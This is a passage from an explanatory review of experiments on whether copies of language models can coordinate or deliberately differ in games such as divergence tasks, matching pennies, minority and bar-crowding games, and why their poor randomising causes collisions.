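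Hayler and colleagues also tested games in which copies had to take different roles over several turns. In one, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 10 percent of games and Grok 4.1 Fast in 14 percent. In another, two players must pass each other in a narrow tunnel. GPT-5.2 failed in 2 percent of these games, and Grok 4.1 Fast never failed. Players in these games can see what happened on earlier turns and start the next turn from different places.

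The researchers tried to prevent bad assumptions with a short self-check, an instruction to avoid any signal or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. Both models then removed the wall every time in the animal game, but on the bridge Grok's failure rate doubled to 30 percent because each copy waited for the other to go first. The rule that the Leader crosses first is arbitrary, but the players need some such rule. The same self-check is the "avoid arbitrary conventions" method that did poorly in DivvyBench.

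Newer models can settle on compatible roles when they have time to prepare. Chirra and colleagues gave models up to two hours to test and revise their programs. Their games included a cooperative cooking game with a separate program for each player's position. In one kitchen, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 points with the partner from their own session and 191 with partners from other sessions. Programs trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with others.

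## Why models collide: tests of randomness, reasoning and identity

Copies of one model seem to collide mainly because their reasoning leads them to the same unusual answers and because they are bad at choosing at random. Ballestero and colleagues varied their experiment to separate these causes from others, such as knowing too few answers or misreading the goal. Other researchers have tested how randomly models choose when there is no partner to avoid.

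### Models know enough answers

A model that could name only a few cities would often repeat itself. To test for this limit, Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of their 16 models to list 100 valid answers to each question, or all of them if there were fewer. Each model made 50 lists per question.

Most lists came close to the target. Thirteen of the 14 models averaged at least 98 valid cities, and o4-mini averaged more than 97 valid answers on every question except letters and months, where it listed all 26 letters and all 12 months. Excluding those two questions, the lowest average for any model was 57, for DeepSeek 14B on athletes. Two copies picking uniformly at random from the same 57 athletes would match less than 2 percent of the time, so a shortage of answers cannot explain the collisions.

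### Copies can share a good strategy and the same answer

Models might also collide because they misunderstand what the game rewards. Ballestero and colleagues checked this by using two methods to analyse the text that models wrote before answering.

The first method analysed single sentences. The researchers kept 227,907 sentences that contained words such as "obvious", "rare" or "random", and converted each into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They then matched each sentence to the closest of six reference points, which stood for choosing or avoiding an obvious, obscure or random answer. They compared meanings instead of counting words because a sentence that contains "obvious" may be about avoiding obvious answers.

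In the second method, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text as a whole under one of eight labels, such as "obscurity" or "randomization". The researchers gave it the question and the general structure of the experiment, but not the writer's goal or which model wrote the text.

Both methods showed that the models' reasoning suited the goal. When picking, models mostly wrote about obvious answers or gave no strategy. In the coordination game, they looked for answers that others would think of or that formed a natural meeting point. In the divergence game, they mostly looked for obscure answers, and some tried to avoid the obscure answers that another player would think of.

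Models used strategies suited to the divergence game 68 percentage points more often in that game than when picking, while their agreement rate fell by 31 points. A model can therefore aim for an obscure answer and still collide with a copy that chose the same one. When naming months in the divergence game, the models chose September 30 percent of the time, though it had not been among their five most common choices when picking. Perhaps they rejected January and December as too obvious and then reached September by similar steps.

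The models' written reasoning is weaker evidence of what caused their choices than of their aims. Ballestero and colleagues did not edit a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They cite an earlier study by Fish and colleagues that linked models' written reasoning to their actions, but that link may not hold for these games. Several commercial models also provide only a summary of their reasoning.

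The reasoning texts contain especially little evidence about the models that did worst. Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which matched their copies most often in the divergence game, together wrote only 385 sentences of reasoning for about 1,800 answers. DeepSeek-R1, which matched its copies least often, averaged about 179 sentences per answer. The good strategies in the texts therefore come mostly from models other than those three.

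### Drawing an answer from a list

After a model listed its 100 answers, the researchers showed it the list and asked it to pick one uniformly at random. They compared these picks with one another and with the answers from the divergence game.

| How the two players chose | Two copies of one model | Two models drawn from the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Both played the divergence game | 26% | 8% |
| Both drew from their own lists | 12% | 3% |
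| One played and the other drew | 4% | 3% |

In the first two rows, both copies use the same method, so neither has a role that could help them differ. Drawing from a list cuts their matches by more than half. Copies can therefore vary their answers much more than they do when they reason about the game. The comparison doesn't fully isolate randomness, because the longer list and the instruction to choose randomly may each have helped.

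The 12 percent match rate is still far above the roughly 2 percent that two copies would average over the 12 questions if a computer program drew fairly from the lists. On a question with 100 answers, they would match at most about 1 percent of the time, but the average is higher because there are so few letters and months. Most of the remaining matches must therefore come from models favouring some items on their lists.

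In the third row, one copy draws from a list and the other looks for something obscure. These two methods often lead a model to different answers, so the copies match only 4 percent of the time, as rarely as people do. To use this in practice, the copies would have to know which of them should draw, and that knowledge would work like a public role.

Ballestero and colleagues conclude that the models' limited ability to randomise does not fully explain their poor results. That seems right, but this limit is still part of the explanation, since copies of a model that tried to choose randomly still matched three times as often as people who were paid to differ.

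### Models describe probabilities that they cannot follow

Experiments without a partner show how uneven a model's random choices can be. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 percent of the runs. Two copies would therefore match at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if every number were equally likely. When the researchers ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52 percent of runs.

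Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had favourite numbers, but different ones: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. This may help explain why two different models collide much less often than two copies of the same model.

Models also fail when the instruction gives exact probabilities. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. The model used the probabilities only to pick the likelier answer.

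In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same pattern in eight models. When asked to answer "1" with probability 49 percent, the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a more realistic task, models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of the two genes it could have come from, and the evidence implied choosing gene A 40 percent of the time. All five models tested on this task worked out the 40 percent but almost never chose gene A.

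Asking for several answers at once brings the average closer to the target, but Yang and Zhang found that this happens because models use later answers to compensate for earlier ones instead of drawing each independently. When each of ten answers should have been a "1" with probability 15 percent, most models gave exactly one "1" in most sets, although random draws would often give none, two or three. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar result as a strength, since some models' samples matched a target more closely than truly random samples did. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a related tendency to avoid repeating an outcome, even though random sequences contain repeats.

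This balancing does not help two copies that each give one answer. In Yang and Zhang's tests, the first answer in a set was as predictable as a single answer.

Telling a model to simulate a random procedure does not work well either. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o make up a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. To choose A 70 percent of the time, the model was supposed to answer A if the number was below 0.7. But the numbers it produced in this task ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the rule always gave A.

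The same model could describe the probabilities almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured error on a scale from 0 (the answers match the target perfectly) to 1 (no overlap). Across five tasks, the model's ordinary answers had an average error of 0.52. The error fell to 0.03 when the model wrote down the probabilities and a program made the draw.

Part of the problem seems to come from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the error was about 0.2 before this tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Extra training on code did not raise the error. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers teaches a model to repeat the best one. The models were already unreliable before instruction tuning, so the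 tuning makes an existing weakness worse.

Models can also try to outguess an opponent instead of randomising. In one of Yang and Zhang's games, a start-up and a larger rival each choose a luxury or an affordable product. The start-up earns money only if they choose differently: $10 million if it chose luxury and $15 million if it chose affordable. If the rival wants to keep those earnings as low as possible, the start-up should choose at random, with a 60 percent chance of luxury. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead predicted that the rival would expect the start-up to choose affordable and would do the same, so it chose luxury. A copy of the model that followed the same steps would also choose luxury.

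### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the highest setting, copies agreed less often under every goal, which helped them in the divergence game but hurt them in the coordination game. The reverse happened at the lowest setting. Even at the highest setting, people were still better at differing and models were still better at matching.

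The researchers left out three models that wrote unintelligible text at extreme temperatures and two that did not allow such temperatures. A user who needs readable answers therefore can't always raise the temperature enough to see whether it helps. Changing the temperature also had smaller effects on pairs of different models.

Jang and colleagues' results help explain the limit. When they asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70 percent, the model gave A more than two million times the probability of B. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest value OpenAI allows, reduces that ratio to its square root, about 1,600 to 1. Reaching 70:30 would take a temperature of about 17. Yang and Zhang also tried a temperature of 2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its choices barely changed.

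### Telling the model who its partner is

Models might do better if they knew that their partner would reason exactly as they do. In their main experiment, Ballestero and colleagues described the partner in the prompt as another language model. They also tried describing the partner as a person, and as a person using an identical copy of the model. The table shows how the agreement rate between copies changed.

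| Partner described as | Coordination game | Divergence game |
|---|---|---|
| A person using an identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| A person | +0.9 points, possibly chance | +1.2 points |

Mentioning a copy improved results only slightly in both games, but it changed the written reasoning much more. In the divergence game, models wrote 36 percent more sentences and discussed randomising more often. In the coordination game, they wrote less about what would first occur to the partner and more about natural meeting points. This difference between the effects on reasoning and results is another reason not to treat the written reasoning as a full account of what causes an answer.

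The small gain also suggests that ignorance of the partner is not the main problem. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, knowing the partner was a copy made most models coordinate worse.

### Giving copies different personas

People differ partly because they have different lives, so Ballestero and colleagues gave models 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. In each run, the model answered as one of these personas, such as a 31-year-old teacher.

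The personas moved the agreement rates closer to people's, but copies of the same model still did significantly worse than people in the divergence game. When the players were different models, personas made them worse at matching and no better at diverging. Personas therefore have a drawback for users who sometimes need to match, and they may not help if the partner already uses another model.

One reason copies of a model collide despite having different personas may be that a persona changes the answer without making it more random. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o survey questions along with a description of a person, and repeated each combination 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. Two copies with different personas will collide whenever both personas lead to the same fixed answer.

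Varying the wording of the request may help more. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the average error compared with real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36, without extra requests to the model. Changing only spaces, punctuation and a prefix had almost no effect. They did not test this in a divergence game, but the results suggest that two firms using the same model may collide less if they phrase their requests differently.

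### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A model can fail to randomise because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it does not follow the right ones. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested for these two failures separately in six recent models. Three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three were open-weight (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

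The game was asymmetric matching pennies, in which one player (Row) wants to match and the other (Column) wants to differ. A predictable player loses money because the opponent can exploit the pattern. In the version below, each cell gives Row's prize, then Column's.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row: Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

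In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player's two actions equally good. Column's prizes are balanced, so Row should choose Top half the time, however large the $80 prize is. Column has to offset that prize. If Column chooses Left with probability q, Row's two actions are equally good when:

80q + 10(1 − q) = 10q + 20(1 − q)

The solution is q = 1/8, so Column should choose Left 12.5 percent of the time. Foster also used versions in which the large prize was two or four times the smallest, instead of eight. The prompt described the opponent only as another participant and did not mention randomising.

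When they reasoned before answering, all six models favored the large prize. As Row, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 percent of the time in the version above. People chose Top 96 percent of the time in an experiment that Goeree and Holt published in 2001.

The models often worked out the equilibrium correctly. In a sample of replies that Foster read, all 28 from Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 derived the right probabilities and then gave a reason for choosing one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

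That reasoning is defensible in a single game, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But when every copy reasons the same way, an opponent who learns the pattern can exploit it. To estimate how much the opponent could gain, Foster used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and tested that action on the other half. The opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than in equilibrium, depending on the model.

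The other task had no opponent or prizes. Foster asked the models to choose a given letter with a stated probability, using nine values from 1 to 99 percent. When they reasoned first, four of the six models chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal, and the other two almost always did. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

### What a random-number tool repairs

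Foster then let each model choose whether to request a random number between 0 and 1 from a program, and how to use it. The table compares reasoning models without and with the program. Errors are average distances from the right probabilities, in percentage points. The last two columns cover the version of the game with the $80 prize and the same payoff ratios at higher stakes.

| Model | Error with stated probabilities | Error in the game | Games in which it used the tool | Agreement between copies as Row |
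|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 90% → 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% | 95% → 52% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 93% | 94% → 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 56% | 99% → 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 38% | 98% → 66% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 2% | 99% → 98% |

When the probabilities were stated, the tool solved nearly the whole problem. Because the number of trials was limited, even a perfect randomiser would show an average error of about 2.5 points in the commercial models' tests and 1.3 in the open-weight models' tests. The models used the tool in almost every trial and usually followed a simple rule, such as choosing the letter if the number was below its stated probability.

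The game was harder because the models had to decide to randomise. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of games when the large prize was twice the smallest, but in only 2 percent when it was eight times the smallest. A large prize seems to have made one action look so attractive that the model did not randomise. Nemotron usually asked for a number but did not always use the right probabilities. As Column, it chose Left 31 percent of the time instead of the correct 12.5 percent.

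With the tool, an informed opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Its gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

The version with the smallest prize gap is most like a divergence game, because neither action pays more overall. In that version, every model used the tool in at least 96 percent of games, and copies chose the same action in about half of all pairs, the lowest rate two identical players can reach with two actions. Without the tool, all six models almost always chose the action listed first when they played as Row. Access to random numbers may therefore help more in a pure divergence game than in the game with the $80 prize, but Foster did not have copies play each other.

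Two simpler changes worked less well. Showing models their own earlier choices brought most of them close to an even split, but they got there by alternating. Five of the six switched in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices at 50:50. Two copies that start with the same letter and alternate would collide every time.

Raising the temperature increased the variety of some models' answers more than others'. Foster tested this only on answers without reasoning. At the lowest setting, Qwen3.8 gave nearly the same answer every time to 122 of 216 versions of the game prompt. At the highest usable setting, it did so for only 2. For Gemma 4, the number fell only from 201 to 152. At a temperature of 2, 13 percent of Gemma 4's replies in the game were invalid.

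### How people compare

People do not randomise reliably either. In matching pennies, they were drawn to the large prize as strongly as the models were. Foster also cites experiments in which a group's average choices were close to equilibrium but individuals' choices were not. Professional tennis players and penalty takers, who have practice and high stakes, come closer to equilibrium.

When one option is more likely than another, people tend to match probabilities, so they sometimes choose the less likely option, which the reasoning models almost never did. These findings fit the earlier point that people may succeed in the divergence game without randomising carefully.

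### Looking for a cause inside the model

Researchers can also look for the causes of a choice in a model's internal calculations. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did this for Llama-3-8B in the prisoner's dilemma. They measured which action the model favoured after each of its 32 layers, the successive steps through which it processes text. The model favoured defecting for about three quarters of the layers, then its probability of cooperating rose to 95 percent before ending at 39 percent. The researchers could push the final choice towards either action by adjusting one pattern of internal activity, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than the model's written reasoning.

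The mechanism does not explain collisions. It depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and stopped working when the researchers used neutral labels. They did not look for a mechanism behind poor randomising.

The study's behavioural results in ordinary matching pennies are also less clear than Foster suggests in citing it as evidence that models lock into nearly one action. When the models answered without reasoning, only the 8B model drifted towards one action over 50 rounds. The three larger models used both actions about equally, but they alternated, which an opponent can predict. The prompt had also told the models that the equilibrium was an even split.

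### Which remedies work

Many experiments measured models' draws directly and found them uneven. The evidence that copies reason their way to the same obscure answer is good but less direct. It comes from the texts, the common answers and the drop in matches when one copy uses a different method. A shortage of possible answers does not cause the collisions, and they have very little to do with models not knowing that their partner is a copy.

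| Remedy | Effect on differing | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| List answers, then draw one | Matches between copies fall from 26% to 12% | The model writes a long list and still draws unevenly |
| Highest temperature | Fewer matches, but still more than people | Matching gets worse, and some models write nonsense |
| Human personas | Fewer matches between copies | No gain between different models, which also become worse at matching |
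| Random-number tool | Nearly exact when the probabilities are stated | Some models decline it or use the wrong probabilities |
| Public role | Almost always successful in DivvyBench | Both copies need different labels and the same rule |

The most promising remedy for open questions may be to combine two of these by having the model list possible answers and a program pick one at random. By the earlier calculation, copies would then match about 2 percent of the time on the 12 questions, slightly less often than people. Ballestero and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would make a model do badly in a coordination game.

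## Repeated play in groups: does a shared history help?

People who play the same game many times often learn to spread out across the options, even when they cannot talk. Groups of language models have more trouble doing this, because copies that see the same results tend to react in the same way. Past rounds do help some models, mainly those that learn to keep their choice while others switch.

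### Two effects of a shared history

Suppose three copies of a model play a game in which each chooses red or blue in every round and is rewarded for differing from each of the others. With only two colours, at least two copies must match, so the best possible result is one matching pair.

If all three start with red, each sees two red neighbours and switches to blue. Each then sees two blue neighbours and switches back. A longer record does not end this loop, because every copy has the same record.

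The loop ends if one copy happens to keep its colour while the other two switch. The copies then have different histories, which can serve as roles, as they did for the agents reaching for coloured balls. The copies can all keep their current colours or, if one position is better than the others, take turns in it.

A shared history can also do harm by giving everyone the same cue. If a road was empty yesterday, every driver has the same reason to take it today, and if they all do, it jams.

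### How people share a limited number of places

Economists study this problem with market entry games, in which each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entering pays less as more players enter, while staying out usually pays a fixed amount. With the payoffs experimenters usually choose, the number of entrants in equilibrium is at or just below the market's capacity.

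*The minority game* (Kets, 2007) reviews such experiments and finds that people quickly get close to that number without communicating. Individuals, however, keep changing their choices. In a 1998 experiment by Erev and Rapoport, total entry soon approached equilibrium, but the variability in people's choices did not shrink with experience.

Experiments on route choice had similar results. The average number of drivers on each road was very close to equilibrium, but large swings continued to the end. Selten and colleagues found that some drivers switched roads after a traffic jam, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to switch. These opposite responses partly cancel out, so the drivers don't all switch at once. The researchers could not classify 42 percent of the participants, so the two responses may be only part of the explanation.

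In the minority game, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. With 11 players, at most five can win. People's average choices are close to equilibrium in this game too, but Kets reports that the swings in their choices do not fit a model in which everyone tosses a coin.

Bottazzi and Devetag found that groups of people did better in the minority game when they saw the results of several past rounds instead of one. When people also saw everyone's individual choices, they switched sides less often. But in the market entry game, Erev and Rapoport found that showing people the others' choices could lower average payoffs. Small groups of drivers sometimes learn to take turns, but Kets considers this unlikely in large groups.

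Simulations suggest that a shared history can hurt a group if its players remember too few rounds for the group's size. Each simulated player has a few random rules, such as choosing A if B won the last two rounds, and uses the rule that would have done best so far. Players who remember m rounds can tell 2^m histories apart. If 2^m is small compared with the number of players, too many players follow similar rules, and the group does worse than if everyone tossed a coin. With a somewhat longer memory, more players follow opposite rules, and the group does better than it would by tossing coins.

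Only one of the experiments below, a number-guessing game, compares groups of language models with groups of people. In the turn-taking experiment, people played with a model but not with one another. The studies of crowding and colour choice mostly compare models with random choice.

### Taking turns with a partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, is an early test of repeated play. It appeared in 2025, but the models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier.

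The players repeated the battle of the sexes for ten rounds and saw all previous choices. If both chose football, Player 1 got 10 points and Player 2 got 7. If both chose ballet, Player 1 got 7 and Player 2 got 10. If they chose differently, neither got anything. People often solve this game by alternating, so the researchers wrote a simple program that alternated.

GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched the program only half the time. However, when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they asked it to predict the same moves as an outside observer.

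The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own. As Player 1, it began to alternate in round 5 and matched in eight of the ten rounds. As Player 2, it matched in three rounds, down from five before.

Two copies of GPT-4 matched in six of ten rounds without this instruction and in all ten with it. With the instruction, they chose Player 1's favourite every time instead of taking turns, so Player 1 earned 100 points and Player 2 earned 70. All the matching rates in the paper are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests that each pair played only one ten-round game, so small differences mean little.

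Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play with GPT-4, telling them that their partner might be a person or a program. People matched more often and scored higher when GPT-4 predicted their move before choosing its own. No two people played each other, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 was a better or worse partner than a person.

### Making guesses add up to a hidden number

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) provides the best comparison between people and models, using the game Group Binary Search. In each round, every player privately guesses a number, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. All players get the same feedback. In some games they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in others they also learn by how much.

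Players in this game have to divide a task without talking, although it isn't strictly a coordination or divergence game. Suppose three players are together 30 too low. They win if each adds 10, but if each tries to fix the whole error by adding 30, they end up 60 too high.

The researchers compared four models with people from a 2011 experiment by Roberts and Goldstone. Each of the 18 sessions had 2 to 17 players and ten games of up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of games solved when the models reasoned step by step.

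| Players and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, size of error | 98% | 98% | 100% | 77% | 48% |
| 2–3, direction only | 86% | 100% | 96% | 89% | 96% |
| 4–7, size of error | 64% | 80% | 72% | 12% | 4% |
| 4–7, direction only | 48% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 76% |
| 10–17, size of error | 50% | 30% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| 10–17, direction only | 35% | 45% | 30% | 10% | 15% |

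People in groups of every size did better when they knew how large the error was. Gemini and Llama did much worse with this information, perhaps because it led every copy to correct the whole error.

Maini and colleagues conclude that models generally did worse than people, but in the table DeepSeek-V3 beat people in four of the six rows and tied in one. People beat every model only in the largest groups with full feedback, and that result comes from only 20 games played by four groups of people.

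Even the more successful models played differently from people. The researchers measured how strongly a group reacted by comparing the change in its total with its error in the previous round. People corrected 77 percent of the error on average, so they usually approached the number from one side. The models corrected 139 percent, so they tended to overshoot and then reverse direction.

The models also changed their guesses far more often than people did, even when the group was close to the number. People in medium and large groups increasingly stayed put as they got closer. Four percent of people in small groups never changed their guess during a game, compared with 12 percent in medium groups and 19 percent in large ones. No copy of any model did this. When a player stays put, fewer people have to coordinate, so staying put in effect becomes a role, even though nobody assigned it.

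People improved with practice as well. With each further game under the same kind of feedback, they needed about 0.9 fewer rounds if they knew only the direction of the error and 0.6 fewer if they knew its size. Most models hardly improved, and Gemini got worse at using the size of the error.

DeepSeek-V3.1 shows how little a model could gain from experience. In the two-player games, the hidden number was between 51 and 100, so two opening guesses of 25 would always be too low. At the start of its tenth game, the model worked out that about 38 would be a reasonable guess. It then chose 25, as it had in the previous nine games, for consistency.

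The researchers told models in small groups to develop a consistent role that differed from the others' roles, and also showed them the group's total. The models then needed more rounds in five of six comparisons. Mixing different models in a group did not help either. Mixed groups that knew the size of the error solved 14 percent of games with two or three players and none with more.

Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for keeping its previous guess when it gave a sensible reason. During training, the model went from changing its guess almost every round to almost never changing it. Groups often solved more games with a version between these extremes. This supports the idea that constant switching causes some of the failures, although the training may also have changed how the model reasoned about the group.

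### Going to a crowded bar

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar called El Farol that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. If everyone expects the bar to be empty, everyone goes and it is full. The minority game is a simplified version of this problem.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments in which three or four language-model agents chose whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. An agent gained a point if it went when there was enough room or stayed home when the bar was overcrowded, and lost a point otherwise. The agents saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds.

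If four agents each toss a coin to decide whether to go to a bar with room for two, the bar will be overcrowded 31 percent of the time (5/16). It was overcrowded 54 percent of the time with smaller models and 73 percent with larger ones. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason more alike and therefore go to the bar together more often.

The experiments do not establish that the size of the models explains the gap, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the researchers gave the agents and in how they added randomness. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, cautious agents overcrowded the bar 25 percent of the time and optimistic agents 89 percent.

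The optimists seem to have overcrowded the bar by going too often, not by switching at the same moments. Their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and three agents who each independently go 80 percent of the time will overcrowd the bar in 90 percent of rounds.

Coin tossing is also a demanding standard for agents trying to score points, because if the other three toss coins, the fourth wins half the time by going and only an eighth of the time by staying home. In the equilibrium where all four use the same strategy, each goes about 65 percent of the time. The bar is then overcrowded 57 percent of the time, slightly more often than it was with the smaller models.

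The 73 percent figure is hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. The bar is overcrowded only when at least three of the four agents attend, so the average agent must have been in an overcrowded bar in at least 54 percent of rounds. But for their four-agent experiments with large models, Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 agents in a group that averaged only 21 percent.

Mori and Johnson also describe a study by Takata and colleagues in which 20 GPT-4o agents could move around and talk to one another. The agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity. Takata and colleagues considered this behaviour more human than a perfect solution. Mori and Johnson mention no human group in the study, so their account cannot be used to compare the success rates of agents and humans.

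*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tests shared history more directly. In each of 20 rounds, ten copies of a small Qwen model chose whether to go to a bar or stay home. A copy that went scored 10 if at most six went and lost 2 if more did, while a copy that stayed home scored 1. The researchers told every copy the previous round's attendance and varied how many of the others' past choices it could see.

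The group earned 192 points when the copies saw nobody else's choices and 125 when they saw everyone's, with later rounds counting for less. A little information helped, but more hurt. The copies did badly even when they saw nobody else's choices. By the same scoring, ten players who tossed coins would have earned about 510, and ten who always stayed home would have earned 128.

Ilami and Heydari chose payoffs and wording that made attendance swing, and the prompt told the agents that going was usually the better choice. Their experiment shows that seeing others' moves can hurt a group of copies of the same model, but it doesn't show how common this is.

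### When more players use the stronger model

A player with a better model may win by predicting what weaker models will do, but this stops working when too many players have the same model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studied this in the minority game.

Suppose the weaker models lean towards side A and choose it with probability 1/2 + e. The stronger model notices this and chooses B with probability q. Let f be the share of players who use the stronger model. The weaker players then push the group towards A with a strength of 2e(1 − f), and the stronger ones push it towards B with a strength of (2q − 1)f. The two sides are equally crowded when these are equal, which happens at the threshold share f*:

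f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

If e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The table shows the expected choices of 100 players around that point.

| Players with the stronger model | Choose A | Choose B | Result for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 32 + 16 = 48 | B wins, so 80% of its users win |
| 25 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 | The sides are even |
| 30 | 42 + 6 = 48 | 28 + 24 = 52 | A wins, so 20% of its users win |

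In each sum, the first number is the count of weaker players and the second is the count of stronger ones. Above the threshold, greater reliability makes the stronger model do worse because more of its users end up on the losing side.

The stronger players could keep an advantage if a few of them moved to A so that B stayed less crowded. They would have to break symmetry among themselves, but they all see the same public record of winning sides, and it does not show who should move.

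Chong and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 11 players, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Players saw the winning side, their own choice and their payoff for each of the last three rounds. They gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 point for a loss. Each run had 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50. The edge in the table is the stronger model's average payoff per round minus the weaker model's.

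| Players with the stronger model | Measured edge | Prediction if they all follow one rule | Prediction if they divide themselves well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The stronger model's advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the formula's prediction of 0.14 for these two models, though the prediction's uncertainty range was wide, from 0.07 to 0.25. At a share of 0.55 (six of 11 players), the stronger model did clearly worse than the weaker one.

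When all 11 players used the stronger model, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, more than the 0.25 they would lose by tossing coins. When all used the weaker model, they lost 0.26, almost the same as by tossing coins.

The reversal does not prove that the stronger model was predicting the weaker one, because any six of the 11 players who make the same choice form a majority and lose, whatever their reason. The best evidence of prediction would be an advantage for a lone player using the stronger model, but the measured advantage was 0.11, smaller than its standard error of 0.13.

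The researchers then gave every player a private random number in each round and told players they could use it however they liked or ignore it. The stronger model's copies made less similar choices when there were two or six of them, but not when there were three. The random numbers did not restore the copies' edge, which was −0.24 with six copies, based on a single run. A lone copy lost its earlier small edge.

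The models made little use of the number. They could have used it by choosing A whenever it was below one half. The stronger model's choices fit that rule 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Similarly, some models tended not to use a random-number tool in games with a large prize.

Even if a model randomised its choices, it would have to do so by the right amount. With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, if half the players use the stronger model, each of those players has to replace about two thirds of its choices with coin tosses. This fraction rises with the share of players who use the stronger model, and the players in this study did not know that share.

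The study tested one pair of models with one prompt, ran each setting one to three times, and included no human players. It clearly explains how a better model can lose its value as more players adopt it, but provides only preliminary evidence that this happens.

### Learning to wait

Memory was more useful in the triangle game from the start of this section, which comes from *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also used rings of five and 11 agents, where each agent wanted to differ from its two neighbours. Agents saw their own and their neighbours' past colours and kept private notes, which they could revise every round. The researchers ran each ring five times, with 15 rounds per run.

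The table shows how close each method came to the best possible result, averaged over the rounds. A score of 100 means the agents had only one matching pair throughout, and 0 means no improvement on the starting position.

| Method | 3 agents | 5 agents | 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, a reasoning model | 73 | 58 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random choice | 69 | 54 | 50 |
| Program that updates its colour 30% of the time | 75 | 80 | 83 |

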